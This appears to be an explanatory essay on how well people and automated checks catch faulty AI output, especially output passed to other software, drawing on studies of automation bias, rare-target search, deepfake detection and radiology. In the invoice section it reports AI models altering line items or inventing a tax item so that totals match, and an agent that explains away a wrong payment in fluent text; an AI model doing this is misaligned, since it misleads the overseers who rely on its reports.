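# Human Oversight of AI Outputs That Machines Consume

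## People and machines as users of AI output

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound, video, program code and data. Often a person uses the output, as when someone asks a chatbot a question and decides what to do with the answer. But a growing share of AI output goes to other software. For example, a model might read a company's incoming mail and record what it finds in a database, and another program might then act on the entry before anyone has looked at it. Human oversight of AI often relies on a person to inspect an output and stop it if it is wrong. It is hard to say whether people catch fewer failures when the output goes to a machine, and discussing the question requires some terms from software engineering.

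An invoice can illustrate most of these terms. Suppose a furniture supplier bills a company €1,840.00 for eight chairs, and an AI model that reads the scanned page returns €18,400.00, with the decimal point one place too far to the right. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software that turns documents into text and tables, uses the opposite error as a test case by inserting a decimal point into a table cell, so that 35 becomes 3.5. An early version of the benchmark's scoring formula treated this change as a rewording and deducted too few points.

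Companies have many chances to make such a mistake. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, repeat an estimate of 550 billion invoices a year worldwide. Dates and prices appear in several formats across the Spanish invoices in their dataset. Microsoft already sells products that can automate supplier payments from end to end, according to *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), a press release from Braintree, a consultancy in that business.

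### Who or what uses an output

Engineers have long counted programs among the users of a system. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out to standardize the vocabulary of reliable computing in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which defines users as "entities (humans or other systems)" that receive a service. For AI output, it helps to distinguish between people, conventional programs and other AI agents.

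A person who reads, views or hears an output can compare it with everything else they know. A conventional program follows fixed instructions and uses only the parts of the output that its programmers wrote it to use. The program may be a database, which stores records for other programs to look up, or it may sit behind an API (application programming interface), the set of requests through which one program obtains a service from another. For instance, a shop's website charges a customer's card by sending the card number and an amount to a payment company's API. A Communications of the ACM article describes AI models that turn messy system logs into orderly records and send them to monitoring programs.

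An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment API, and acting on the results. Unlike a database, it can interpret a sentence and might question an odd figure, but it does not wait for a person unless its designers make it wait. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* distinguishes agents from generative AI because agents execute actions directly through digital tools, so a failure can cause a financial loss or a breakdown in a critical process. Conventional programs and AI agents that act directly on an AI's output are both machine consumers.

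### What machines check before they act

Perceptual media are outputs that people look at or listen to, chiefly images, audio and video. Prose also goes mostly to people. Code and structured data go mostly to machines, and they usually have to pass a machine check, which is an automatic test before use. They may also undergo human review, in which a person deliberately inspects the output before use.

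Programmers write code in a language that people can read. A compiler translates it into instructions that a processor can run, and stops with an error message if the code breaks the rules of the language, for example by adding a date to a name. The compiler has no information about what the program is for. Suppose an AI writes the company's invoice program, which stores amounts in cents and must divide by 100 to show euros. If the AI writes 10 instead, the invoice again lists the chairs at €18,400.00. The compiler still translates the faulty line, because dividing by 10 is valid code.

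A test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, can find this fault. A test with a known invoice would fail at once. But a suite covers only the cases its author thought of, so code can pass every test and still be wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines work by AI agents that passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, but still had security flaws.

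Structured data is output arranged in fixed fields that a program reads. The most common format for exchanging it is probably JSON. The introduction to JSON Schema lists its basic elements as objects, arrays, numbers, strings of text, true-or-false values and an empty value. A schema formally describes which fields the data must have and what type of value each may hold. A schema for an invoice might require the supplier's name as text, a currency from a short list and the amount as a number.

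AI companies can now force a model's output into such a format. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, describes a feature that makes the model's reply conform to the developer's schema, which can include a minimum and a maximum for a number. The guide warns that the result "can still contain mistakes". In the chairs example, 18,400.00 fits the schema as well as 1,840.00 does. A maximum of €10,000 would stop the wrong amount, but it would also stop a correct invoice for a delivery van. That invoice would be a false alarm, meaning a sound output that a check or a reviewer flags as faulty. A company that gets too many false alarms will raise the limit.

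A loud failure produces an error signal, such as a crash, a rejected file or an error code. A silent failure is a wrong output that its user accepts and acts on without any such signal. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), most broken API calls by agents are easy to see because the API returns an error, takes too long or sends malformed data, but some show none of these signs.

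Other authors use these terms differently, which can mislead readers of the literature. Avižienis and colleagues call failures signaled or unsignaled and reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, counts a failure as silent if its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. An error code in a log file that nobody opens is silent in this sense, even though the machine reported it.

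### The wrong amount in three places

Suppose the AI tells a clerk in a sentence that the supplier has billed €18,400.00 for eight chairs, due on 30 November. The clerk can work out that this makes €2,300 a chair, and she may remember that this supplier's bills usually stay under €2,000. Nothing flags the error, so finding it depends on her stopping to look for the original page, and she may well not. People tend to check an automated system's output less than they should, which psychologists call automation bias, and a clerk with two hundred such sentences to read before lunch has little time to check each one. Still, someone who could recognise the absurd price does see it.

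Suppose an AI writes the wrong amount owed to a supplier in a database field, and a payment program reads the field every evening and pays whatever is due. The record satisfies the schema, so the program sends €18,400.00 to the supplier's bank. Every component has worked as its makers intended. Had the AI written "eighteen thousand four hundred" in words, the schema check would have rejected the record immediately and someone could have corrected it. The check catches this harmless formatting mistake but can't detect an expensive error in the amount.

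A careful company would add a check that the prices of the items add up to the total. This catches an error in the total alone, but not one where the AI model has also changed the items to match. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models read receipts and invoices, found that they occasionally changed the price of an item, or made up a tax item, so that the sum matched the total. An invoice read as eight chairs at €2,300 each, with a matching total, would pass the check. Comparing the invoice with the original purchase order would work better, since the order is separate from the misread page, but small purchases often have no order. Partnership on AI lists starting a financial transaction among an agent's irreversible actions, though in practice the company can ask for its money back if it notices the error.

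In another version of the story, the AI that read the page instructs a second agent to pay the furniture supplier €18,400.00 and update the spending forecast. The second agent could look up older invoices and query the figure. But the instruction doesn't include the scanned page, and it presents the amount as fact. So the agent pays, raises the forecast for office costs, and adds a line to the monthly report attributing the rise to a large furniture purchase.

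The wrong number now has an explanation, and a manager who reads the report finds nothing odd in it. Wu, who documented incidents in a working agent system over eight weeks, considers this kind of failure the most dangerous because the AI model turns an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, similarly found that faulty runs often finished without any hard error signal and gave plausible but unusable answers.

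Giving the work to agents can also remove people from the process. In many finance departments, one employee enters an invoice, another approves it and a third releases the money, so several people see the amount. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI access to a company's email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can concentrate those controls in a single identity.

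### Outputs with both kinds of user

Many AI outputs are used by both people and machines. Programmers read source code and processors execute the compiled version, but people and machines use different information from the same line. A programmer reads a variable name such as "amount in euros" as a statement about the number it holds. The compiler treats the name as an arbitrary label, and the number may well be in cents.

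Structured data can have human readers too, and their approval may be weak evidence that the data suits the programs that use it. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. All the summaries were valid JSON that a stakeholder could read and approve, but none met the data contract, the agreed specification that downstream users depended on. Presumably the prose read well enough that readers had no reason to look for what was missing.

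A machine can be the user even when the output is a picture. For example, an AI tool might clean up the scan of the chair invoice and pass it to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier may file the cleaned page as a payment reminder because of changes in the image too small for anyone to see, while a person who looks at the page sees an invoice.

The kind of output and the kind of user therefore vary separately. A study that finds people better at spotting faulty pictures than faulty code cannot establish by itself that machine use made the difference, because the output, the user and the type of fault all changed at once. A cleaner comparison would keep the fault fixed, like the €18,400.00, and change only who or what receives it.

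### Where a gap could come from

The question is whether people find a smaller share of the faulty AI outputs in a given line of work when a machine uses the output than when a person does, and if so, why. A smaller share could have three causes, which call for different remedies.

Reviewers may notice less when they inspect output meant for machines. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the faulty outputs they receive that they flag. Someone who receives 20 wrong invoices and flags 15 has a catch rate of 75%. Researchers usually measure it with planted errors, which are faults they insert on purpose. The clerk's catch rate could well drop if she reviewed the database record instead of the sentence, where 18400.00 is one of forty fields and the number of chairs is in another.

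In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives psychological reasons to expect code reviewers to miss problems. Programmers who work on unfamiliar code without AI can't make progress until they understand it. A reviewer of an AI-written change that has already passed the automatic checks can accept it without understanding it, and may do so in the mistaken belief that they do understand it. Faulty AI-written code also looks plausible, because a language model generates what is likely to come next. The argument rests on general findings about human judgment, not on measurements of code review. Part of it also concerns who wrote the code more than what will run it, since a plausible tone can just as easily lead a reader of prose to miss a wrong figure.

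Reviewers may also spot errors as well as before but receive fewer outputs to check. Companies automate a process partly so that nobody has to look at each item. If a company asks its clerk to inspect only payments above €20,000, the payment for the chairs goes through unseen, although she might have spotted the wrong price in a second. Her catch rate on the payments she does inspect stays the same, so the company would need to lower the threshold rather than give her a clearer screen.

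Finally, people may fail to notice the fault once the output is in use. Some faults that pass every check are discovered in use because they affect somebody. Any reader of a magazine may notice that an AI-generated portrait has six fingers on one hand, but a database field has no such readers. Avižienis and colleagues note that people may recognise some failures only afterwards, through their consequences. Discovery then depends largely on who is affected. Had the AI misread the bill as €184.00, the supplier would have complained within days. A supplier overpaid by €16,560 has less reason to complain, and the company may not find out until an auditor checks the accounts.

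## Where a failure is caught and where it slips through

Up to three things can keep a faulty AI output from becoming a silent failure. A machine check may reject it, a person may flag it during human review, or somebody may discover it in use, usually after it has done some harm. If a company produces N outputs, the number of silent failures is

N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − r × h) × (1 − u)

where p is the share of outputs that are faulty, c is the machine check's catch rate, r is the share of passing outputs that a person reviews, h is the reviewer's catch rate, and u is the share of the remaining faults that people discover in use. The formula multiplies r by h because reviewers can only catch faults in the outputs they receive.

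Suppose two companies each produce 10,000 outputs, and 10% of them are faulty (all numbers here are invented). One company makes illustrations for magazines. It has no machine check (c = 0), but clients and readers notice 70% of the faults that get out (u = 0.7). The other extracts invoice data for a payment program. Its machine check catches 60% of the faults (c = 0.6), but people discover only 10% of those that get out (u = 0.1). At both companies, a person reviews a fifth of the passing outputs (r = 0.2) and catches half of the faults in them (h = 0.5).

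| | Illustrations | Invoice data |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the machine check | 0 | 600 |
| Caught by human review | 100 | 40 |
| Discovered in use | 630 | 36 |
| Silent failures | 270 | 324 |

The invoice company has more silent failures than the illustrators, although it stops 640 faults before release and they stop only 100. Its reviewers find 40 faults and the illustrators' reviewers find 100, but their catch rates are the same. The invoice reviewers find fewer because the machine check has already removed most of the faults. A manager who counted only the faults that reviewers find would wrongly conclude that reviewers do worse on data.

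Failures that people notice also do harm. The illustrators release 900 faulty pictures and the invoice company releases 360 faulty records. The illustrators are worse off if a fault does its damage at once, as an embarrassing picture does when it appears in print. The number of silent failures matters more when a fault, such as a wrong price that a program reads every evening, keeps doing damage until someone finds it.

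Since p, r and h are the same for both companies, the order depends only on (1 − c) × (1 − u), which is 0.30 for the illustrations and 0.36 for the data. The order reverses if the invoice company's machine check catches more than two-thirds of the faults, or if people discover more than a quarter of the remaining faults once the data is in use. It also reverses if clients and readers notice less than 64% of the faults in the pictures. Human review would have to change much more to reverse the order. At the reviewers' present catch rate, the invoice company would need to review over half of its passing records. Even a perfect reviewer who saw one record in five would leave 288 silent failures.

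The formula assumes that the company picks outputs for review at random. A rule that sends only the largest payments to a clerk may do better than random selection if errors tend to produce large amounts. The formula also assumes that someone corrects every fault a reviewer catches. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-assistance program, treats detection and correction as separate steps. In its main scenario, an AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags. When reviewers looked only at what the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors if either figure was lowered to 60%. If the AI flagged every error it was able to detect, 21 did, but there were still some types of error it could not detect.

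### Faults that pass the machine check

In the formula, h is the reviewer's catch rate on faults that have passed the machine check. It may be quite different from the reviewer's rate on an ordinary mix of faults.

Suppose 600 of the invoice company's 1,000 faults are easy to spot and 400 are hard, and its reviewer catches 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If the machine check removes exactly the 600 easy faults, the reviewer catches only 20% of the rest. A company that reviewed every record and relied on the overall rate would expect 200 faults to get past its reviewer, but 320 would. Two checks are dependent when a fault that gets past one is more likely, or less likely, to get past the other. A second check adds less when it misses more of the same faults as the first.

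Large errors are probably easier for people to find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They detected 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A schema that sets a maximum invoice amount also removes the largest errors first, so it may leave the reviewer with the ones that are hardest for people to find.

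A reviewer's catch rate can also be higher after a machine check than before it. The machine easily finds a missing field in a long file, which a person might overlook. The faults that remain may include ones a clerk could spot, such as the chairs at €2,300 each.

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggest when a second look is likely to help. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, so a second look has a fresh chance of finding them. People missed hard-to-see targets more consistently. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same displays twice. In one comparison, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent. Different AI checkers also catch partly different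 errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.

### Hits and false alarms

A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms. A clerk who flags every invoice has a catch rate of 100%, but the company can't pay any of them. Psychologists therefore measure both the hit rate (the catch rate) and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the person flags.

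Signal detection theory uses these rates to separate skill from caution. It assumes that each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags it if the suspicion exceeds some threshold, called the criterion. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard measures are

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones. A reviewer who raises the criterion flags fewer items of both kinds, so the catch rate falls even though the reviewer is as good as before at telling them apart.

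A reviewer can have a good reason to raise it. If the invoice company's machine check rejects no sound records, its reviewer receives 1,880 records, of which 80, or about 4%, are faulty. The illustrators' reviewer receives 2,000 pictures, of which 10% are faulty. Suppose each reviewer catches half the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items. Each then raises 90 false alarms, but the illustrators' reviewer catches 100 faults and the invoice reviewer only 40. Most of the invoice reviewer's flags are therefore mistaken, and people may well become reluctant to flag items when that happens.

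### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Non-expert volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage, with no time limit. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later account of the work, they completed about 2,000 trials in which tools were rare and a few hundred in which half the images contained one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, recount that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images had one and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were less common when tools were rare. Wolfe's group suggested that people who keep correctly answering that nothing is there start to give up the search sooner.

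Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people who missed the tool had often seen it but answered too fast. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool in images of up to 18 objects. Half could not change an answer, and their misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. The others could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4% and 10% at the same two shares, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wolfe and two colleagues replied in 2009 that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Answers in the experiment took less than three seconds on average, so hasty key presses would explain little about why a reviewer who spends several minutes on an invoice misses an error.

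Stronger evidence comes from doctors at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the images the radiologists read. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

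The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. The formulas above give a higher criterion in the clinic and a d′ of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. These figures are rough because the clinic results pool different readers. Besides the rarity of cancer, the settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them.

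People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players looking for 78 illegal items in an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects misspelled supplier names might therefore still miss a rarer error, such as a misplaced decimal point.

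Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so journals may have favored striking results and the true effect may be smaller. The criterion also shifted more when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells adjusted their criterion to rarity only when they had such feedback. People who review invoices seldom get it, so laboratory results may overstate the problem in an office, although Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback.

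These experiments all used pictures, so it is a guess that people who read database records or code behave the same way. If they do, improving a machine check would leave fewer faults for the human reviewer after it, who would then catch a smaller share of them. The company would still usually gain from the better check. In the invoice example, the check removes 600 faults, while human review catches at most 100 at the present catch rate and workload.

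Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. They instead mixed in extra images with known targets and told people the answer afterwards, which raised the catch rate for real targets, but mainly for those that resembled the planted ones. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Another possible cause is that attention drifts when there is little to find, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to this.

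### Automation bias

A reviewer of AI output starts from an answer the AI has already given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias that researchers found in settings such as aviation. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. Both could affect someone who reviews data after a machine check, because the AI has supplied the value and the check has not flagged it. For code, Spinellis gives the examples of overlooking a missing test and accepting a routine that duplicates another.

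In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The gap between each group's two figures includes any help from correct suggestions as well as any harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated, so the results may not carry over to a real product.

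Comparing people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice avoids this last problem. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a wrong AI answer replaces a person's correct one.

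In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Members of the public switched to a wrong suggestion 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy 3.9% of the time. These rates are much lower than the mammography results would suggest. But the participants had already formed their own view, whereas a reviewer of AI output usually sees the AI's answer first. The invoice clerk might be less prone to the bias if she had to type in the amount from the scanned page before seeing what the AI had read, though this would take up much of the time the AI saves.

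Researchers don't always find automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the bias was weaker in the studies that found it under similar conditions. Many of the other studies used online workers with little reason to check carefully. But expertise and training do not always prevent the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases.

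*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is probably the experiment closest to checking structured data. It asked 2,784 people to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to say whether a figure was wrong. Others also had to supply the correct one, and they accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors if they can approve an output with one click but must fill in a long form to correct it.

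Rarity and automation bias may both work partly through how many faults a reviewer expects. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of missing a fault. In this model, longer checking finds more faults but with diminishing returns, and the reviewer's best choice gives a catch rate of

h = 1 − q₀ / q

where q is the share of outputs that the reviewer believes to be faulty and q₀ is the share below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find a fault and ten minutes to repair it, and a missed fault costs ten hours. This makes q₀ about 0.85%.

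Under the model, a reviewer at the invoice company who expects 10% of the records to be faulty would catch 92% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who knows that the machine check has cut the share of faulty records to about 4% would catch 80%. One who believes the share is only 1%, perhaps because every record has passed the check, would catch 15%. Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer, and people may not weigh consequences so precisely. When the AI reviewer was told that 3% of drafts were faulty but the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts. It let none through when it was given the true rate.

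A lower catch rate adds more silent failures when people review more of the records. If the invoice company's reviewer caught 15% of the faults in the records they reviewed instead of 50%, there would be about 25 more silent failures if they reviewed a fifth of the passing records, and 126 more if they reviewed all of them.

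## How well people find errors in images, sound, video and prose

Suppose the furniture supplier uses an AI model to make pictures for its catalogue. One picture shows an oak chair with five legs. Another shows a flawless beech chair, although the supplier asked for oak. A viewer may try to tell whether an AI made these pictures, or whether they show what they should. Almost anyone might take the picture of the beech chair for a photograph, but the person who ordered it would reject it.

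Most of the data concern whether people can tell that media is AI-made. Reviewers of AI output usually have a different task, because they already know that an AI made it and have to judge whether it is right.

### Telling whether media is AI-made

A deepfake is AI-generated media designed to look real, often in order to deceive. In a typical experiment, people see or hear a mixture of real and fake items and label each one. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 48.9% to 62.1%. Their results by medium were:

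| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |

Guessing at random between two options gives about 50% accuracy, and every interval in the table includes 50%. The data are therefore consistent with guessing, but they don't rule out some skill, especially for audio, where the interval from eight results runs from 38% to 83%. The intervals overlap too much to rank the media.

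Accuracy also reveals little about the catch rate. When half the items are fake,

accuracy = ½ × [H + (1 − F)]

where H is again the hit rate, here for fakes, and F the false-alarm rate. Accuracy is 50% whenever H equals F. Someone who calls everything real scores 50% and catches no fakes, while someone who calls everything fake also scores 50% and catches them all.

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each and another 1,901 to rate 70 short videos. The first group judged 31% of the fake faces and 33% of the real ones to be fake, so they could not tell the two apart. An automatic detector classified 97% of the same faces correctly. The second group judged 50% of the fake videos and 25% of the real ones to be fake, an accuracy of 63%.

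In *What you see is not what you get anymore* by Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), 104 people judged 50 images of landscapes, buildings and rooms. They were right 63.7% of the time, almost the same accuracy as for the videos. They flagged 68% of the AI images as fake, but also 41% of the real photographs. Sensitivity (d′) comes to about 0.7 in both experiments, a rough figure because it pools many people. The people who judged the images caught more fakes than those who judged the videos, mainly because they were readier to call something fake.

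Elsewhere, people tend to call things real. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments with 13,197 participants and found an overall accuracy of 56.1%, with higher accuracy for real faces than for fake ones. They conclude that people perform above chance, whereas Diel and colleagues could not rule chance out. The two averages are nearly the same, though, at about six percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

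Training with feedback, help from an AI and similar measures raised accuracy to 65.1% in Diel and colleagues' analysis. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of 40 studies, found that such measures had mixed results, that accuracy varied widely and that studies measured it in different ways.

Some of this variation comes from the items themselves. Participants in a study by Högemann and colleagues recognised 87% of images from the generator Kolors as AI-generated but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, and they were almost as confident about the FLUX.1-dev images. Differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, and differences between people for less than 1%, so picking the best judges from this group would have helped very little.

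Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that an AI had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which it had extended the edges of real footage, 43% of those it had made from a written description, and 64% of the real clips. They therefore called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones synthetic, which is fewer than half of all clips. These figures point slightly against the paper's conclusion that people tend to assume a clip is synthetic.

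In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2% accuracy. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, so always answering "AI" would have scored about 67%, well below the participants' average. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people, but it used images chosen because they were difficult, which may explain much of the difference. Both studies used generators from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be harder to recognise, although people also gain practice.

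Some studies of sound and text test whether people can tell AI output from a human's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. In another, people judged text from OpenAI's GPT-4o to be human-written 77% of the time after a five-minute chat. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which health professionals seemed to do better, recognising 73% of the patient messages written by an older model, GPT-3.5. But they recognised only 50% of the messages written by doctors, so they also often mistook human writing for AI output.

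Combined judgments from several people can be much more accurate than one person's. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) recruited 100 people to identify deepfakes in each of two collections of 1,000 videos. Each person watched 60 videos, so each video had about six judges. Individuals were right 74% of the time on one collection and 78% on the other. Combining their judgments, with more weight given to people who had done well on other videos, raised accuracy to 89% and 93%. Published pictures and videos also have many viewers, so people may discover a fault after publication even if each viewer is a poor judge, provided that those who notice it report it.

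### From fake media to faulty content

Researchers who test whether deepfakes seem real often start by discarding those with the faults a reviewer would look for. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed fake faces with visible distortions, and the designers who worked with Sarfraz and colleagues made several versions of each clip and kept the best. People's low scores at spotting deepfakes therefore apply to fakes that had already been screened, and do not show that people overlook faulty pictures. The screening suggests that people can find visible faults, but these experiments do not measure how many the screeners missed.

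Högemann and colleagues invited participants to explain why an image looked AI-made, and counted 576 reasons in 511 comments on the AI images. Of these reasons, 178 concerned things that made no sense in the scene, such as odd plants or furniture, and 82 concerned physics, such as shadows at impossible angles. One participant noticed that a window did not reflect the palm tree in front of it. Comments were optional, and the analysis left out those on real photographs. Since participants also flagged 41% of the real photographs as AI-made, they may often have seen faults that were not there.

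The beech chair has no visible fault, so a reviewer needs to know that the supplier asked for oak to reject it. Deepfake experiments cannot measure how often reviewers catch errors in general, however many people take part, because participants judge only whether a picture is real. A direct test would give reviewers the original request and a mix of pictures, some faultless and some with known faults such as a sixth finger or the wrong wood. Researchers would then count both the faults that reviewers catch and the faultless pictures they wrongly reject.

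### Scans with wrong AI marks

Radiology studies come closer to directly measuring how well people find an AI's errors, because experimenters can establish what a scan shows and compare it with what the AI marked. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false mark.

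The three least experienced radiologists judged the spots the AI had falsely marked to be certainly clear in 63% of cases without the AI, but in only 23% with it. The three most experienced did so in 63% of cases with or without it. The AI also helped the least experienced radiologists find real aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%. A hospital that removed the AI to prevent false alarms would lose this benefit.

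False marks are probably easier to check than missing ones, because the reader knows where to look. If an AI leaves a tumour unmarked, the reader has to search the whole image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without an AI's marks. For cancers that the AI missed, their median catch rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

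Reviewers don't always trust an AI more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader follows a first, who may be a person or an AI. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a different experiment, in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

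*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with a disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them (88%). That percentage is not the share of the AI's errors that the radiologists caught, because it leaves out every error that most of them accepted.

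### Mistakes in transcripts and notes

Some clinics now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by doctors who used one in Dutch, gives examples of errors they caught. The tool turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care, and the heart medicine nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. It also wrote advice to continue chemotherapy into a cardiologist's note.

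Such errors are easy to notice because they make no sense in context. If the tool had written the wrong dose of the right medicine, the note would have read normally, and the doctor would have had to remember the dose or replay the recording to catch the mistake.

People can correct many transcription errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers removed all such errors from about seven of every eight notes that had them. This is far better than people do with deepfakes, but someone who checks their own dictation knows what they meant to say.

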